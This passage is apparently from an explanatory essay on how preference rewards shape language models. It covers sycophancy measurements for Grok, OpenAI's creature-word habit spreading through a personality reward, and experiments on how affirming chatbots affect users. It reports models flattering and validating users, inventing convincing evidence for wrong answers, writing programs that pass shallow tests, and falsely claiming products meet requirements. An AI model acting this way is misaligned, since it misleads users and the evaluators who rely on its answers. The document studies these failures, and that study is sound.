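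But Grok 4.20 did little better than Grok 4 on another test. xAI added opposite opinions to two copies of each of a set of real questions and counted how often the model's two answers differed substantially. The rate was 0.36 for Grok 4 and 0.35 for Grok 4.20 in single-agent mode. A model can therefore resist false claims while still adjusting its opinions to suit the user. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a sycophancy rate of only 0.04%, but this comes from a different internal test, so it can't be used to measure the change since Grok 4.1.

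### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

A reward for personality can also spread a habit unrelated to agreement. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why several generations of its models compared things to goblins and other creatures. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics and included "goblin" at the request of a safety researcher who had noticed the word a few times. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases did not seem alarming, and the cause remained unknown for months.

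The habit grew stronger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that most of it came from the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting whose system prompt included instructions to use playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response with the personality as without it.

The prompt explained some of the difference, but OpenAI suspected that training had amplified it. It compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI doesn't say how many datasets it examined, how large the bonus was, or whether the reward came from a reward model or an AI judge.

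The company applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But mentions also rose without the prompt during training, by nearly the same proportion. If the rate doubled from 1 in 100 answers to 2 in 100 with the prompt, for example, it might double from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 without it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could carry the habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
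2. Some of the playful answers mention goblins, so the update reinforces the word as well.
3. The policy mentions goblins more often in the answers it samples during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those answers as examples for a model to imitate.
5. The model that imitates them becomes more likely to mention goblins, which gives later training more goblins to reinforce.

The fourth step resembles preference leakage, where student models picked up a teacher's wording far more strongly from imitating it than from training on its choices. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the imitation data for GPT-5.5. It also found other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

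The evidence is stronger for the first three steps than for the last. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. This fits the idea that reused answers carried the habit into the new model. But GPT-5.5's training began before OpenAI found the cause, and the company doesn't say whether that training still included the Nerdy reward. It also reports no training run without the reused answers, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much the answers and the reward each contributed.

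OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of creatures then fell in one version of GPT-5.4. For later training, the company removed the reward and filtered out data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 needed another remedy, so OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning irrelevant creatures to the model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool. Gizmodo's *The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt and that the public could read it before OpenAI published its explanation.

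Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, based a controlled experiment on the goblin case. They trained separate copies of two small models to mention goblins under each of 15 system prompts, then tested whether the habit appeared under other prompts. They did the same for three other behaviors, which gave 120 trained models. Before training, they measured how far each prompt moved the model's internal activity from its default state. Behaviors trained under prompts closer to the default tended to spread more widely. The correlation between this distance and how much a behavior stayed confined to its training prompt averaged 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other.

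When models were trained to mention goblins under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely to other prompts. When they were trained under a playful prompt, the goblin rate remained 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others. The other prompts therefore averaged at most about 38%, so the habit was concentrated under the playful prompt but could still have appeared often elsewhere. These models learned the habit by imitation rather than from a reward, so the experiment supports the claim that a habit can spread beyond its training prompt but does not reproduce OpenAI's training.

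Zhao and colleagues also found that earlier training under the default prompt made later habits spread more widely, even when the two stages taught different behaviors. This could matter for OpenAI's loop, because reused answers may change the default model and make the effects of the next personality reward harder to confine to that personality. In a separate reinforcement learning experiment, a KL penalty designed to preserve a reference personality cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt tested, while keeping the gains in accuracy.

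### What the tests missed

| | GPT-4o | Grok 4.1 | Goblins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the signal | User ratings, added to other rewards | Reasoning models that judged style and personality, among other rewards | A reward for the Nerdy personality |
| What spread | Flattery and validation across ChatGPT | Agreement with wrong suggestions, cause not established | Creature words, beyond one personality and into a later model |
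| Who noticed | Expert testers, then users | xAI, in its own sycophancy test | Users, a safety researcher and other employees |
| What missed it | Offline tests and A/B tests | Blind preference comparisons and LMArena | Evaluations and training metrics |

User preference data was a poor warning in the first two cases because it favored the new model. OpenAI had no release test for a fault that researchers already knew about, whereas xAI had such a test and published the result, but released the model anyway. A test for a known fault like sycophancy protects users only if a bad score can delay the release, which OpenAI's new rules are meant to allow.

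Nobody would have thought to test for goblins before release, so people found the problem by using the models and reading their answers. Liu and colleagues discovered in the same way that a highly rated policy was refusing requests. Once OpenAI suspected a word, it could count how often the word appeared and compare rewards for answers with and without it. "Goblin" is rare enough in ordinary conversation for a rise of 175% to stand out. A reward that slightly favored vague reassurance would be harder to trace this way, because reassuring phrases also appear in many good answers.

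## What preferred answers do to the people who receive them

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked an answer, but people can like an answer that leaves them worse off. To test for this, researchers randomly assign people to different answers or models and measure something besides liking, such as whether people solve a problem or try to repair a quarrel. People who look for agreeable answers may already differ from everyone else, but with random assignment, a later difference between the groups comes from the answers or from chance.

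### Agreement in personal conflicts

Raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether this agreement does harm in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They first measured how often 11 models affirmed what a user had done or planned to do. On 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models affirmed the poster's behavior in 51% of cases on average. On 6,560 statements describing harmful acts, such as deceiving an employer, they affirmed the behavior in 47% of cases.

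In the team's best-known result, models affirmed users 49% more often than people did. On general requests for advice, people affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the detailed results put the models 48% higher. These figures are probably percentage points, because the chart labels each model by its difference from the human rate. That would put the models' average near 87%. The rates exclude replies that took no clear side, which left only 885 of 3,027 replies to the general requests for a typical model.

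Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested what such replies do to people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit readers had found them at fault, then read a reply that either affirmed or criticized their behavior. One also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, a live chat, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an affirming or a critical model for eight rounds.

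| Effect of affirming replies, in points on a 7-point scale | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

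People thus preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologize or change their behavior. They also put more trust in the source that affirmed them. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had been criticized apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had been affirmed. Neither a warm tone nor what participants were told about the source had a detectable effect on how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends.

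The live chat was the most realistic of the three experiments and produced the smallest effects. It concerned conflicts in which nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right to grow more confident. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions straight after one conversation, and all participants lived in the United States. Every comparison was between affirmation and criticism, so the criticism may have produced part of the difference by making people more apologetic. The team had considered neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

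### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Cheng and Lee, added a neutral comparison in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. The researchers instructed GPT-4o to agree with the user's views in the supportive version. In the neutral version, they gave it no instructions about taking sides and used a second model call to remove any validation from its replies. In a separate test with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the supportive version did not make participants blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. This test did not measure willingness to apologize, so it does not contradict Cheng and colleagues, but the result makes it more likely that criticism accounted for some of their effect.

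The main experiment followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those assigned to a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. Compared with the neutral group, people who used the supportive chatbot felt better after each conversation, found it more helpful and felt better understood. But they reported being slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They also came closer to treating the chatbot and their friends and family as equally good sources of advice.

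These effects are small, and several expected harms did not appear. People did not spend less time with others or become less intellectually humble, and their emotional well-being did not differ. The researchers also chose topics on which uncritical support could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects might be weaker in ordinary use.

In another experiment, 500 people talked briefly with supportive, neutral and challenging versions of the chatbot, without knowing which was which, and chose one to continue with. A majority (54.6%) chose the supportive version. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. Preference pairs made from these choices would record only that the supportive version won, so they would give a reward model no information about whether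 usefulness was the reason.

### Wrong answers that persuade

Both teams decided in advance which replies would be agreeable, rather than training a model on preferences. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did train models, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, and then tested whether people could still tell right answers from wrong ones. Their experiment used 7-billion-parameter models that are now several generations old, and later criticism has changed what one can conclude from it.

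In one task, the model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who had the story in front of them, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions. The researchers sampled 250 questions for each task and compared the models before and after training with PPO.

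| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers that people accepted | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model trained on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Story questions, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

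Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the first reward model in the table, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. The trained models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers and wrote tangled programs that passed the few tests an evaluator had time to try. When Wen and colleagues trained models with the true answers as the reward, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes fooled people far less often.

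Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the story task had been almost impossible to learn. During training, the policy received only about the first tenth of a typical story. GPT-4o judged that, in 86% to 88% of cases, this fragment contained too little information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The policy therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, and the reward model couldn't detect wrong answers, so persuasion was the main way to raise the score.

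Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the missing text explains most of the difference.

*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source, and that cutting long inputs is common practice. But their original paper did not mention either choice.

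The corrected run is evidence in favor of preference training, because a reward model based on general human preferences made the answers considerably more accurate. However, it covers only one of the three settings, and people did not evaluate the new answers. A model can make fewer mistakes while making the remaining ones more convincing. The original human results still show what can happen when neither the policy nor the scorer has access to the truth. That lack of access is strange when training a model to answer questions about a story, but it is often unavoidable with personal advice, because raters don't yet know how the advice will turn out.

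### Plans that look useful

People may misjudge an answer even when nobody has trained the model to persuade them. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) had language models write two plans for each of 300 mathematics and trivia questions. The 126 participants picked the plan they expected to help them more, then received one of the two at random and tried to answer the question with it. The team rated each plan by how accurately and quickly people answered with it, adjusting for each person's skill.

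The plan most people preferred was the more helpful one for 52% of the mathematics questions and 56% of the trivia questions, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o and six reward models did little better, at 51% to 60%. People did about equally well whether they received the plan they had picked or the other one, so the result isn't simply due to different people needing different plans.

For a trivia question about a filmmaker's notable works, people preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one to look for his major films. The livelier wording led several people to the wrong page, and only 67% answered correctly with that plan, compared with 100% with the plainer one. More generally, people preferred plans with fewer steps, and in trivia they preferred plans that repeated words from the question. Most failures happened because people carried out a sound step badly,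 which is hard to foresee when reading a plan.

The agreement figures probably understate how well people choose, because an average of only seven attempts per plan makes the measure of helpfulness noisy. People who used one of the plans did better than those who wrote their own, but participants chose whether to write a plan, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The comparison also does not show whether preference training made the plans better.

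One remedy is to ask for feedback later. *RLHS* (2025) trained Llama-2-7B as a shopping assistant with PPO. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose while real value to the user fell sharply, partly because the assistant falsely claimed that products met the user's requirements. When feedback came after a simulation of the consequences, real value rose throughout training. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found more unverified claims and misleading language after ordinary RLHF in a marketplace test, although more than 80% of responses earned the top satisfaction rating. Delayed feedback still relies on people's opinions, but people have more information when they give it.

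### Liking as a goal and as a sign

These failures all concern answers that are supposed to do more than please the reader. When pleasing the reader is the goal, as with a joke or a friendly tone, a person's choice measures success directly. But a reader can like a plan that doesn't solve their problem. For advice and explanations, liking is therefore only a sign of success, and how reliable a sign depends on how much the person can check before choosing.

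The gains in creative writing are more convincing than the same win rates would be for advice, because a story that readers enjoy more benefits them even if it has no further effect. A nonfiction article that readers enjoy more could still misinform them. In creative writing, readers preferred Rajendhran and colleagues' trained model to the original, and evaluators passed far more of Wei and colleagues' greetings after training.

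Even when the goal is to produce writing people like, liking is hard to measure. Developers have to decide whose liking counts, since writers and lay readers disagreed about the same passages. Judging a single pair of answers also can't show whether a habit becomes tiresome with repetition. A rater may enjoy one comparison to a goblin, while a regular user sees dozens. And a reward model may misjudge what people like, so a policy can exploit its errors. But if the reward model predicted people's lasting tastes perfectly, training against it would produce what the developer wanted. For advice, a reward model that perfectly predicted what people like would still reward pleasant but misleading answers.

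### Consolation

Consolation combines both purposes. The note to Maria is meant to make her feel less alone, so its success depends mostly on how she feels when she reads it. But her colleague, or an annotator who has never met either of them, chooses between the drafts, and their preference is only a sign of what she would prefer. An annotator may admire an eloquent paragraph that Maria would find exhausting.

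A chatbot that consoles someone directly may make claims it cannot check. Suppose Maria tells it that she feels guilty for not visiting her father in his last week. It could acknowledge how painful that is or assure her that she did nothing wrong. Both replies may comfort her, but the assurance is a claim the chatbot cannot check, and it may affect how she treats a brother who did visit.

In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, people sought emotional support much more from those close to them than from AI, yet they rated the supportive chatbot well above the neutral one for providing it. After one conversation with the supportive version, people felt more strongly that they had talked about their situation enough, and they expected it to take slightly more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them. The experiment cannot show whether feeling less need to talk would be a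 relief to someone in mourning or would lead them to miss a conversation that would have helped more.

Users' accounts are similarly mixed. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some people valued ChatGPT's agreement as support during hard times, while others lost motivation when they realized their confidence rested on flattery. These accounts cannot show how the same people would have fared with a more candid chatbot. Developers also have a reason to give people's preferences some weight. Balepur and colleagues warn that training only for measured benefit could become paternalistic, and a grieving person may reasonably want comfort before advice.

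A developer could use readers' preferences to decide how a consoling reply sounds, and another standard to decide what it affirms. The experiment that varied warmth gives this approach some support, since a warm tone alone did not detectably change how people judged their own behavior. Tone and content may be harder to separate in training. In the work cited in connection with Grok 4.1, models fine-tuned to be warmer also affirmed more false beliefs.
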